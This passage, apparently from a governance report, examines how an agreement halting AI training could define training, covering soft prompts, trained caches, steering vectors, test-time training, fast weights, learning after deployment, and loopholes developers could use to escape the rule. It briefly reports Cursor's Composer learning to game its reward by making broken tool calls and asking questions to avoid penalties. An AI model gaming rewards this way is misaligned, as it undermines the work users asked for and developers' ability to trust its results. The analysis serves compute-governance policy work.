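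Prefix tuning does poorly on recent models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) attributes this to a trade-off in which any attention to the prefix reduces attention to the user's text. Soft prompts still have specialized uses. *SPADE* (2026) trains one on human writing and another on AI writing, then classifies a text by which prompt explains it better. It describes the underlying model as "untouched", and a developer's lawyer would say the same to argue that no training run had taken place.

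### Trained caches

To answer questions about a long document, a system normally runs the document through the model and keeps the KV cache. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, train a much smaller cache to do the same job. The model first generates conversations about parts of the document. It then predicts each conversation twice, once with the relevant text in its prompt and once with only the trained cache. The loss measures the difference between the two sets of predictions, and training backpropagates it to the cache's keys and values. Eyuboglu and colleagues call this "essentially equivalent to prefix tuning".

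On average, these trained caches matched the performance of the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. One cache held a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written resources. A Llama model translated better with this cache than with the book's first 130,000 tokens in its prompt. The caches also did better than LoRA adapters in the same role, so an agreement that covered adapters but not caches would leave out the more effective method.

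In 2026 a team at Amazon extended the method to collections of hundreds of documents. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, compressed each document twentyfold for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights:

| What the model had | Patient records | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5% | 2.9% |
| Trained cache | 78.9% | 45.0% |
| Full document in the prompt | 87.4% | 66.8% |

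Caches trained separately interfered with one another. With all 20 patients' caches loaded, accuracy fell to 26.0 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among five answers. Training the caches together raised it to 77.8 percent.

Hardalov and colleagues report that gradients and optimizer state quadruple the memory that the caches need during training. Training a cache involves nearly everything that a training run does except changing the model's weights. The trained cache has the same format as an ordinary KV cache, and a server can load it in much the same way. An inspector could not classify a cache from its format alone and would need to know how it was made.

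### Steering vectors and representation edits

A steering vector is a list of numbers that the system adds to a layer's output while the model runs. Many steering vectors are made without training. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes running a model on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Adding the difference during later requests pushes the model toward the chosen concept.

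Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, with one vector for each layer and every original weight frozen. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trained numbers, as many as a rank-16 adapter has for one matrix of that width. They trained and tested four models on grade-school mathematics:

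| Model | Before training | Steering vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

The scores near zero probably make the gains look larger than they are, because an answer earned a reward only if it was in a particular format, which an untuned model may rarely produce.

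Another reason for caution is that a vector's gain can come mostly from changing how the model begins its answers. In a follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it closed more than half of the gap to full training. But adding the word "To" at the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about three-quarters of the vector's gain. They also found that vectors trained on Llama-3.1-8B gave the Instruct version 74 percent of the gain it got from its own vectors, so an agreement that registers a set of vectors should specify which models may use it.

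Representation edits are more flexible because the correction depends on what the model is processing. The best-known version, LoReFT, replaces a layer's output h with

h + Rᵀ(Mh + c − Rh)

The developer trains R, which selects a few directions in the model's internal activity, and M and c, which calculate new values for those directions. Li and colleagues show that, for a single token, this edit is a LoRA update to an extra layer that would otherwise pass its input through unchanged. LoReFT normally edits only some tokens, which is the main reason an engineer cannot merge it into the existing weights.

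For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Numbers trained | Where they are usually stored |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 100 tokens | 409,600 | A separate file of embeddings |
| Prefix, 10 tokens | 655,360 | Keys and values at every layer |
| Trained cache, 1,000 tokens | 65.5 million | A saved KV cache |
| One steering vector per layer | 131,072 | A separate file of vectors |
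| LoReFT, rank 4, one layer | 32,772 | A separate file for R, M and c |

### A steering vector is a bias stored elsewhere

Many layers multiply their input x by a matrix W and add a bias b, a list of learned numbers. If the system then adds a steering vector v, the output is

(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v)

Adding v to the output therefore has the same effect as changing the bias from b to b + v. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as versions of one formula. A bias is a weight by any normal definition, and the MIRI clause names biases as an example of parameters.

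The bias b and the steering vector v train the same way, because the loss depends on them only through their sum and so has the same gradient with respect to each. In the toy model y = w × x + s, s could be either one. For an input of 3 whose correct answer is 9, the model outputs 6.54, so the gradient for s is 2 × (6.54 − 9) = −4.92 in both cases. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 then moves s from 0 to 0.0492. Under the bare rule, that step is training if s is in the model's registered file but not if it is in a separate steering file.

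*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". This is true of a weight matrix alone, since any matrix times an input of zeros gives zeros. It is also true of the original Llama and Mistral designs, which have no biases, so an engineer would have to add one. Li and colleagues regard that as a change to the architecture, though one that adds almost no computation. Adding a bias of zeros doesn't change the model's behavior, so an agreement could permit it and count only later changes to the bias. A fixed bias can replace a steering vector only if the system adds the same vector for every token of every request.

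Soft prompts raise the same problem. Storing the 100 trained rows in the embedding table, as the entries for 100 special tokens, would change W, but saving them in a separate file would not. Prefixes and trained caches are harder to move into the weights. Li and colleagues prove that a prefix generally cannot be folded into the existing weights of the part of the model that processes it. The bias argument therefore cannot bring caches under the rule, and an agreement would have to name them to cover them.

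Developers can also convert a finished weight update into vectors stored outside the weights. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) turns weight updates into vectors that the system adds to layers' outputs. The weights stay unmodified, and accuracy is nearly identical. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive steering vectors that approximate a weight update and calculate limits on the error. If the rule is based only on the registered file, the result could depend on which format the developer chooses after the run.

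### Widening the definition of weights

One fix is to define weights as any numbers that are set by optimization and affect the model's output. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is "adjusted through training" and helps determine its outputs. That wording works in SB 53, which uses the term in its rules on securing weights and reporting incidents, but it would be circular in a definition of training unless "optimization" replaced "training".

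The wider definition covers soft prompts, trained caches, trained steering vectors and LoReFT, wherever the developer stores them. Whether it covers steering vectors made by subtraction is less clear. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging such differences exactly solves a least-squares problem, which means the average minimizes the total squared error. A lawyer could therefore call a simple average an optimization, and could say the same of some formulas for merging models.

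Ordinary text is a bigger problem for the wider definition. Suppose a program tries a thousand wordings of an instruction, has a frozen model answer test questions with each, and keeps the best. The computer stores the winning prompt as a list of integers, one per token. A search chose these numbers and they affect the output, so they count as weights under the wider definition. By the same reasoning, an employee who tries ten wordings and keeps the best has trained the model, and so has an engineer who tests several temperature settings.

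Requiring gradients would exclude these cases, but it would also exclude the adapters that Kulkarni and colleagues trained by trial and error, which the rule should clearly cover. California's phrase "in a frontier model" might exclude text, but it would reopen the question of whether a trained cache is in the model.

### How far the MIRI phrase reaches

The MIRI clause describes parameters as specifications of how information propagates. Trained steering vectors easily fit this description because they act as biases. Trained caches fit too, because their keys determine how much of each stored value reaches the current token. A soft prompt produces keys and values at every layer, so it probably fits as well. The clause's verb, "optimizes", also gives a good reason not to count every chat as training, because filling a cache with a user's text does not improve any score.

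The verb does not settle how to classify a text prompt found by automated search. The search selects prompts by score, and the winning prompt fills the cache with keys and values that affect how information moves through the model, much as a trained cache does. Some researchers already describe such searches in terms of weights. For example, *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026) treats each prompt revision as an implicit weight update.

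The mathematics behind that description is sound, but if equivalence to a weight change were enough for the legal test, every request to a chatbot would be training. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2.18, and a prompt raises that input from 3 to 4. The output is then 2.18 × 4 = 8.72. Without the prompt, the layer would give the same output if its weight were 8.72 / 3 ≈ 2.91. If the prompt raises another token's input from 5 to 6, the matching weight is 2.18 × 6 / 5 ≈ 2.62. Any prompt can be described this way, with a different imaginary weight for each token. *Learning without training* (2025) develops the idea for full-sized layers and acknowledges that the weights "are not actually updated".

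Mazzawi and colleagues made these imaginary changes real by fitting a single fixed change to many tokens and writing it into a small Gemma model. Without the instruction, the altered model translated French words correctly 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for the original model with the instruction. On naming capitals, the altered model scored 47.6 percent and the original 79.0 percent. This procedure changes W, so the bare rule covers it even though it uses no backward pass.

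The agreement could draw a workable line by adding to W any stored numbers that someone has optimized and that do not enter the model as ordinary input, such as text made of tokens from its fixed vocabulary. Soft prompts, trained caches and trained steering vectors would then count, and text prompts would not, however someone found them. Some evidence suggests that this distinction reflects a real difference. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to translate soft prompts into English, and the translations kept only 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance on average. A better translator might narrow the gap. The rule would still exclude any capability that developers gain by searching for better text prompts, and the experiment with "To" shows that text sometimes captures most of the benefit.

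If drafters excluded text prompts from the definition of a training run with the MIRI draft's word, "prompting", a developer could argue that prompt tuning is a form of prompting and is therefore exempt. An exception for "text prompts" would avoid that problem.

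## Test-time training: weight updates that are discarded

In test-time training, a system changes a model's weights while it handles a task and discards the changes afterwards. Such a change is an ephemeral update, while a persistent update stays in place and affects later requests. A soft prompt or trained cache, by contrast, leaves the model's weights frozen, but a developer can save it and use it for years.

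Under the bare weight-update test, the same computation is training just before the system restores the original weights and not training just after.

Researchers use "test-time training" for two techniques, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) calls "related but distinct". One is to fine-tune an ordinary model on the task at hand, and the other is to design a model with weights that change whenever it reads text.

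### Fine-tuning a model for one task

Akyürek and colleagues worked on ARC, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows two to seven examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Their system handled each puzzle in four steps:

1. It set one example aside as a practice question, with the other examples as hints, and repeated this for every example.
2. It rotated, flipped and recolored the grids to make up to 250 practice questions.
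3. It trained a LoRA adapter on them, going through the set twice.
4. It answered the real question with the adapter switched on, then started the next puzzle with a new adapter.

A model with 8 billion weights improved from 18.3 to 47.1 percent on the public validation puzzles, partly because it answered several transformed versions of each puzzle and voted among the answers. The score was 53.0 percent when the method started from another team's model, compared with 9.0 percent for GPT-4o, a leading general model of the time. A hundred puzzles took about 12 hours on one A100 chip, or about seven minutes each, so each puzzle used at most 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP. By the end of 2024, test-time training had become a dominant approach among language-model entries to the ARC competition, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024).

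Google DeepMind used far more computation for AlphaProof, a system with 3 billion weights that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof handles a problem that ordinary search cannot solve. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations. Reinforcement learning on the variants and the original together then specializes AlphaProof's weights for that problem.

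The table gives results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A TPU is Google's AI chip, and a TPU day is one chip running for a day.

| Method | Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with frozen weights | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
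| Search with frozen weights | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The bottom two rows used 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as the longer search, so the table does not isolate the effect of updating weights. AlphaProof solved three problems this way at the 2024 IMO, taking two to three days on each.

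These runs are large. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning phase took about 80,000 TPU days, so 160 problems at the highest budget of 500 TPU days each would use as much computation. The chips have a top speed of about 9.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 500 TPU days is at most 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, a single problem at that budget would exceed the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring.

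*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applied test-time training to open research problems. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a rank-32 adapter for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on one problem, in 50 rounds of 512 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one outstanding attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its score. With β = 2, an attempt that scores 2 counts about seven times as much as one that scores 1.

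One of the problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where mathematicians try to lower a numerical bound. The best human result was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches by prompting frozen models, had reached 0.380924, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. TTT-Discover also wrote a program for the A100 GPU that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a programming competition.

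Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that a run costs about $500, assuming 19,000 tokens per attempt. At that length, 25,600 attempts use about 4.9 × 10^8 tokens. The model uses about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, and generating a token and training an adapter on it together take about 6 FLOP per weight, so the total is roughly 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

More recent papers vary the method. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports five runs that updated all the weights of the smaller gpt-oss-20b on a single task. The longest generated 17.3 million tokens, which works out to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. *CURIO* (2026) covers seven discovery problems. For each one, the model writes a Python program and a scorer grades the result. The system in *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small guidance model, which proposes high-level changes, while a much larger model with frozen weights writes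 the solutions. Checking only the larger model would miss the weight updates, so an agreement should count the two models as one system, as it should a hypernetwork and its target model.

### Weights that change as a model reads

The other technique goes back to the early 1990s. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes a design in which one network, with ordinary "slow" weights, continually rewrites the weights of another as input arrives. These rewritten weights are called fast weights and serve as a short-term memory.

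Schlag and colleagues showed that a popular way of speeding up language models does the same thing. For each new token, an ordinary attention layer computes a query q, compares it with every key k in the cache, and adds up the values v in proportion to the match. Leaving out one step, which is explained below, the output is

y = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + …

The same sum can be rearranged as

y = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q = Wq

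Here vkᵀ is the table of numbers obtained by multiplying every number in v by every number in k. The layer no longer needs to store keys and values separately. It can keep one matrix W, start it at zero, and update it for each token:

new W = old W + vkᵀ

Suppose one token has key (1, 0) and value 3, and another has key (0, 1) and value 5. A cache stores all six numbers. For the query (1, 0), it gives 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3. The matrix version stores only W = (3, 5) and gives the same answer. After a thousand more tokens, the cache would hold thousands of numbers, while W would still hold two.

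The omitted step is the softmax, which turns the matches into positive shares that add up to one. The softmax prevents the rearrangement, so designers replace it with a simpler function, and the result is called linear attention. Its drawback is limited capacity. If each key has 128 numbers, W can hold at most 128 associations before they start to interfere with each other.

To use the limited space better, Schlag and colleagues had the layer correct W instead of only adding to it:

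new W = old W + β(v − old W × k)kᵀ

The layer looks up what W currently returns for the key, compares that with the right value, and removes a fraction of the error. This update, called the delta rule, is a step of gradient descent on the squared error. With a single weight of 2, a key of 3, a value of 9 and β = 0.02, the new weight is 2 + 0.02 × (9 − 6) × 3 = 2.18. The same arithmetic moved w from 2 to 2.18 in the toy model's first round of training.

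Whether this counts as a weight change depends on what one calls the matrix. Schlag and colleagues (2021) write it as W and call it fast weights. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) gives the same update but writes the matrix as S and calls it a "matrix memory". Under the bare rule, the same computation would be training if the matrix is called weights and inference if it is called memory. This matters in practice because Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models, released in September 2025, use a delta-rule design in most of their layers. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes another version, Kimi Delta Attention, which lets different parts of the matrix fade at different speeds.

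### From fast weights to training on the prompt

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) treated the memory itself as a model. In a TTT layer, the memory can be a small neural network, and each token triggers a gradient step that makes the network better at predicting the token's value from its key. Titans, which Google researchers published in 2025, adds explicit mechanisms for controlling what to retain, according to *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026).

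These designs all belong to one mathematical family. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that a TTT layer whose inner network is a single matrix follows the delta rule. If the layer computes every gradient at the starting weights, the result is linear attention. Even ordinary attention, with its cache, follows from the same setup with a different kind of estimator. A drafter therefore cannot find a boundary between remembering and training in the mathematics.

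Tandon and colleagues' own method looks much more like conventional training. It runs as follows:

1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it, as in pre-training.
2. A backward pass computes gradients from the prediction errors.
3. The system updates weights in the last quarter of the model's blocks. It changes only the MLP layers, which are the large layers between the attention layers.
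4. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights. When it writes an answer, it also updates after every 1,000 tokens of its own text.

A document of 128,000 tokens therefore causes 128 updates. The attention layers reach back only 8,000 tokens, so the model's weights have to store most of what it read earlier. In tests with 3 billion weights, the method used long texts as well as full attention did and was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

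A model needs preparation to benefit from these updates. During pre-training, Tandon and colleagues ran the updates on every text, measured the loss during the updates, and adjusted the starting weights to lower it. In a small experiment, updates without this preparation helped only slightly. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) cites reported gains from this method and a similar one after tens of billions of tokens of training. This preparation is training under any version of the rule, so a halt would stop developers from building new models of this kind, however it treated existing ones.

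Other researchers are trying to reduce the compute and time that test-time training requires. *Select-TTT* (2026) identifies two barriers: special layers often need compute-intensive pre-training from scratch, and updating after each token is slow. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) puts a small set of fast weights inside existing MLP blocks. When a prompt arrives, a formula sets these weights in one step, without a backward pass, before the model starts its answer.

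### Two bad ways to sort the numbers

If an agreement included all of these numbers in W, a linear-attention model would count as training whenever it processed a sentence. During a complete halt, a company could keep running an ordinary transformer that predated the halt, but not a linear-attention model that also predated it. Yet the linear-attention model's matrix serves the same purpose as the transformer's cache, and the system deletes both when the request ends.

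The agreement could instead count every number that changes during use as part of S. That would exempt the linear-attention model, but also Tandon and colleagues' MLP weights, which are part of the model's file and are updated using the same loss as in pre-training. It might also exempt Akyürek and colleagues' adapters and AlphaProof's specialized weights.

*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* suggests a more careful distinction between fast weights, which change with the current input, and slow weights, which stay fixed while the model runs. An agreement could require only the slow weights to stay frozen. This rule works for linear attention, whose matrix starts at zero, but not for Tandon and colleagues' MLP weights, because pre-training sets their starting values and they then change as the model reads.

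The MIRI clause has no exception for temporary changes. The delta rule reduces an error by gradient descent, so it plausibly "optimizes" something, and Tandon and colleagues' method certainly does. Covering these methods would have little practical effect, because reading 128,000 tokens with a 3-billion-weight model takes at most 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 128,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP. But if inspectors treated a whole online service as one training run, it would reach 10^22 FLOP after about 4.3 million documents of that length.

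### Persistence as the dividing line

A drafter could avoid sorting the numbers by using a persistence test, under which a workload is training only if it leaves a weight change in place beyond a set boundary. Inspectors could check this with fingerprints, since a model restored to its registered weights will match its registered fingerprint.

The line between temporary and lasting updates is a choice, because updates can last for any length of time. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes the old division between training and inference as giving way to "a continuum of update timescales". It lists some methods that adapt a model to a single query and others that turn the model's reasoning into lasting memories.

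Two examples show how much the choice matters. In one, an AI agent with 70 billion weights works on a company's software for a week. It processes 100 million tokens and updates its weights every 1,000 tokens, for a total of 100,000 updates and at most 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. In the other, a system uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP for test-time reinforcement learning on a single problem, then resets. That is 50 times the upper estimate for AlphaProof's largest budget and twice the MIRI draft's limit for any training.

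| Changes must end with | Week-long agent session | Single problem, 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Exempt if the session is one request | Exempt |
| The user's access | Exempt | Exempt |
| A 24-hour period | Training from the second day | Exempt on 100,000 H100s, training on 10,000 |
| The contents of working memory (nothing written to disk) | Training if the system saves a backup | Training if the system saves a backup |

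The end of a request is a natural boundary for a chatbot that answers one question, but a less clear one for an agent that receives 200 messages in a week. If every message is a request, the agent has to reset its weights each time and reread its notes. If the whole session is one request, a developer could keep a session open for a year.

Researchers also train on several questions together. AlphaProof can work on many target problems at once with shared weights, and standard test-time reinforcement learning updates a model over a whole test set. *SelectTTRL* (2026) aims to reduce the compute this takes by training on only some of the questions. Akyürek and colleagues found that one shared adapter beat separate ones on a varied set of language tasks. Here, what the model learns from one question helps it with another. The agreement could treat the questions as one request if the user submitted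 them all before the work began.

Drawing the boundary around the user is the weakest option. It protects other people from the changes, but a user may be a company with 100,000 employees, or the developer itself. A laboratory that trained a model for its own staff would never count as training under this version. Changes that one customer keeps for months also raise the problems of learning after deployment.

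A time limit is easy to state and check, but its effect depends on the number of chips. At 40 percent of top speed, 100,000 H100s would finish the 2 × 10^24 FLOP problem in about 14 hours. With 10,000, it would take almost six days and count as training under a 24-hour limit. AlphaProof's three IMO problems would each have exceeded that limit, though more chips might have brought them under it. The rule would favor whoever has the largest data center, and an agreement on dangerous training needs to do the opposite.

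Whether anyone saves the weights to disk has little to do with their effect. Engineers routinely save backups during any computation that lasts for days, and unsaved weights can stay in a chip's memory for as long as the power is on. A legal test that depends on saving could therefore treat two identical week-long sessions differently because one operator saved backups and the other didn't.

The end of the request seems the best of the four boundaries, provided that the agreement defines a request and limits its length. It fits the main reason for an exemption, which is that the next request starts from the registered model.

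### Should ephemeral updates be exempt?

If every request starts from the same weights, nothing the model learns from one user's task carries over to the next user. The model does not get steadily more capable, and no new model is available for anyone to copy or release, so a halt on new models can allow these updates. An exemption would also treat similar things alike by allowing fast weights wherever a cache is allowed. Without an exemption, a complete halt would ban some existing models outright because of their memory design.

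However, the output can outlast the weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the model in their method as "merely a means" to a single best solution. They discard the adapter and keep the solution. Some solutions, such as a program that runs twice as fast on AI chips, could directly speed up AI development.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because frozen models also produce lasting results. AlphaEvolve improved the bound on the Erdős problem without changing any weights, and an agreement that lets people use existing models already allows such results. If the output is a set of training data, any later training on it would still count as a training run. The remaining concern is the extra capability that comes from updating the weights. On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's over the best human result, although it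 is hard to know how far this applies to other problems.

A more serious worry is that, with enough computation, test-time training on a single request could produce a model that nobody would be allowed to train permanently. The model would exist only until the weights were reset, but a dangerous model could do damage within hours, and restoring the old weights would not undo it. The persistence test does not address this because it depends only on how long a change lasts, regardless of its size.

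### A cap on computation per request

A cap would fill this gap. The agreement could exempt ephemeral updates only if the whole request stays below a set number of FLOP. The examples so far cover a very wide range:

| Workload | Computation |
|---|---|
| Reading 128,000 tokens with 3 billion weights | At most 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP |
| One ARC puzzle | At most 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP |
| One task with gpt-oss-20b, longest run | About 5 × 10^17 FLOP |
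| One TTT-Discover problem | About 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Week-long agent session | At most 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP |
| One AlphaProof problem, 50 TPU days | At most 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| One AlphaProof problem, 500 TPU days | At most 4 × 10^22 FLOP |

A cap of 10^20 FLOP would exempt all the runs except AlphaProof's. The smaller AlphaProof budget would exceed the cap even if the chips ran at 3 percent of their top speed. The cap should count the computation used to generate attempts as well as to update weights, because reinforcement learning needs both. It would still leave plenty of room for linear attention, since a model with 70 billion weights could process about 700 million tokens in one request before reaching it.

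Resetting the weights after each request makes the cap more effective. Ten requests of 10^20 FLOP are not equivalent to one run of 10^21 FLOP, because each starts from the registered weights, without the updates made during earlier requests. A user could paste the best solution from one request into the next, but users of a frozen model can do that too. Because the updates are discarded, the agreement should not count the computation in an exempt request toward the model's training total.

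*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight existing proposals and lists limits on total training computation, on post-training and on processing speed, but none on a single request. A speed limit would still let a single request use a large amount of computation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives 10^20 FLOP per second as an example of a limit for running AI. At that speed, the 2 × 10^24 FLOP problem would take less than six hours.

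The MIRI draft may not need an exemption for ephemeral updates. If each request is its own training run, the draft's thresholds already act as caps, and requests using up to 10^22 FLOP can proceed without approval. Larger requests would fit the approval procedure poorly, because developers must submit all the training data before a run starts, and AlphaProof and TTT-Discover generate much of theirs during the run. The draft does let its inspectorate authorize exceptions for activities it considers safe, which could include a mathematics system. A complete halt has no thresholds, so its drafters would have to write both the exemption and the cap into the definition of training.

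## Learning after deployment: weight updates that accumulate

If a system keeps its weight changes from one request to the next, the changes add up. A model that learns a little every night can receive a large training run's worth of computation within a year, even though no single night comes near a limit. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a Gradient Flow newsletter piece, uses the term more loosely to include systems that save memories or revise their own instructions as well as those that update their weights. Only weight updates count as training under the bare weight-update test.

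### Why new learning overwrites old

Suppose training has brought the toy model's weight, w, to 3, so that it correctly answers 9 for an input of 3. It is then trained only on a new example, with an input of 2 and a correct answer of 8. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 8) × 2 = −8, so w rises, and after enough rounds it settles at 4. The model now gets the new example right but answers 12 for the old one, because the loss covered only the new example. Losing earlier learning in this way is called catastrophic forgetting.

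The usual remedy is to mix old examples into each update. With both examples in the loss, w settles at about 3.31, and the model outputs 9.9 and 6.6. A model with billions of weights could fit both examples exactly, but only if the developer still has the old data and can afford to train on it again.

Factories often can't keep all their old data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines maintenance predictions at Bosch, where 25 product configurations came into use over five years and the machines produced too much sensor data to store. Methods designed to limit forgetting lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent relative to the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. A rule that counts any weight update as training would cover all these updates, though nobody proposing a halt on superintelligence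 is worried about them.

Chatbot developers have a further reason to keep weights frozen between releases. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if a model updated on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training.

### Models that already learn in service

The law professor Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. xAI's Grok 4.20, from February 2026, may be a partial exception. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* reports weekly improvements based on real-world usage, but this doesn't show that user data change the weights.

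Opinions differ on how soon this will change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than commonly assumed, while Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes it as fairly distant for frontier models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton has a commercial interest in this claim because he cofounded a company to build agents that learn continually.

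Cursor, which makes a code editor, already updates the weights of more specialized models after deployment. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so it is worth showing. At 10 percent the expected reward is −0.15, so it is better to show nothing.

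The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

This kind of reinforcement learning needs suggestions generated by the current weights, so serving users is one of the steps of training. After each update, Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint before it can collect data for the next update. Deployment and data collection together take 1.5 to 2 hours.

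By 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts all of the model's weights.
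4. It tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Composer also learned some bad habits from the updates. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems by changing the reward. A legal test that treats every later update as a new training run would have to allow such corrections.

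### Models that write their own updates

In Cursor's system, engineers decide what the model learns from. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, hand part of that decision to the model. Their method, SEAL, has the model write a "self-edit", which contains training examples or settings for its own next update. SEAL learns to write good self-edits in two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes several candidate self-edits. The program trains a separate LoRA adapter on each one.
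2. The program tests each adapted model on questions about the passage, without showing it the text.
3. In the outer loop, the program trains the original model to write more self-edits like the ones that worked best.

Zweiger and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights:

| Training material | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
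| The passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% |
| The passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% |

In a second experiment, a much smaller model chose the settings for its own test-time training on ARC puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5 percent) led to a correct answer, up from 8 (20 percent). The researchers had picked the eight test puzzles because the model could solve them with the right settings.

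SEAL does not prevent forgetting. As the model learned passages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. The method is also slow, since testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds.

The legal test is the same whether a person or a model wrote the instructions. Someone's computer still carries out the update, and whoever controls the weights can be responsible for it. The inner loop discards its adapters after testing them, so each looks like an ephemeral update, but the test results determine a lasting change. An exemption for ephemeral updates should not cover those whose results are used to make a persistent one.

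Self-edits could also take forms that the test would not cover. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes how the model runs or improves the software around it. In both studies, self-edits only update weights.

### Blocks that learn at different speeds

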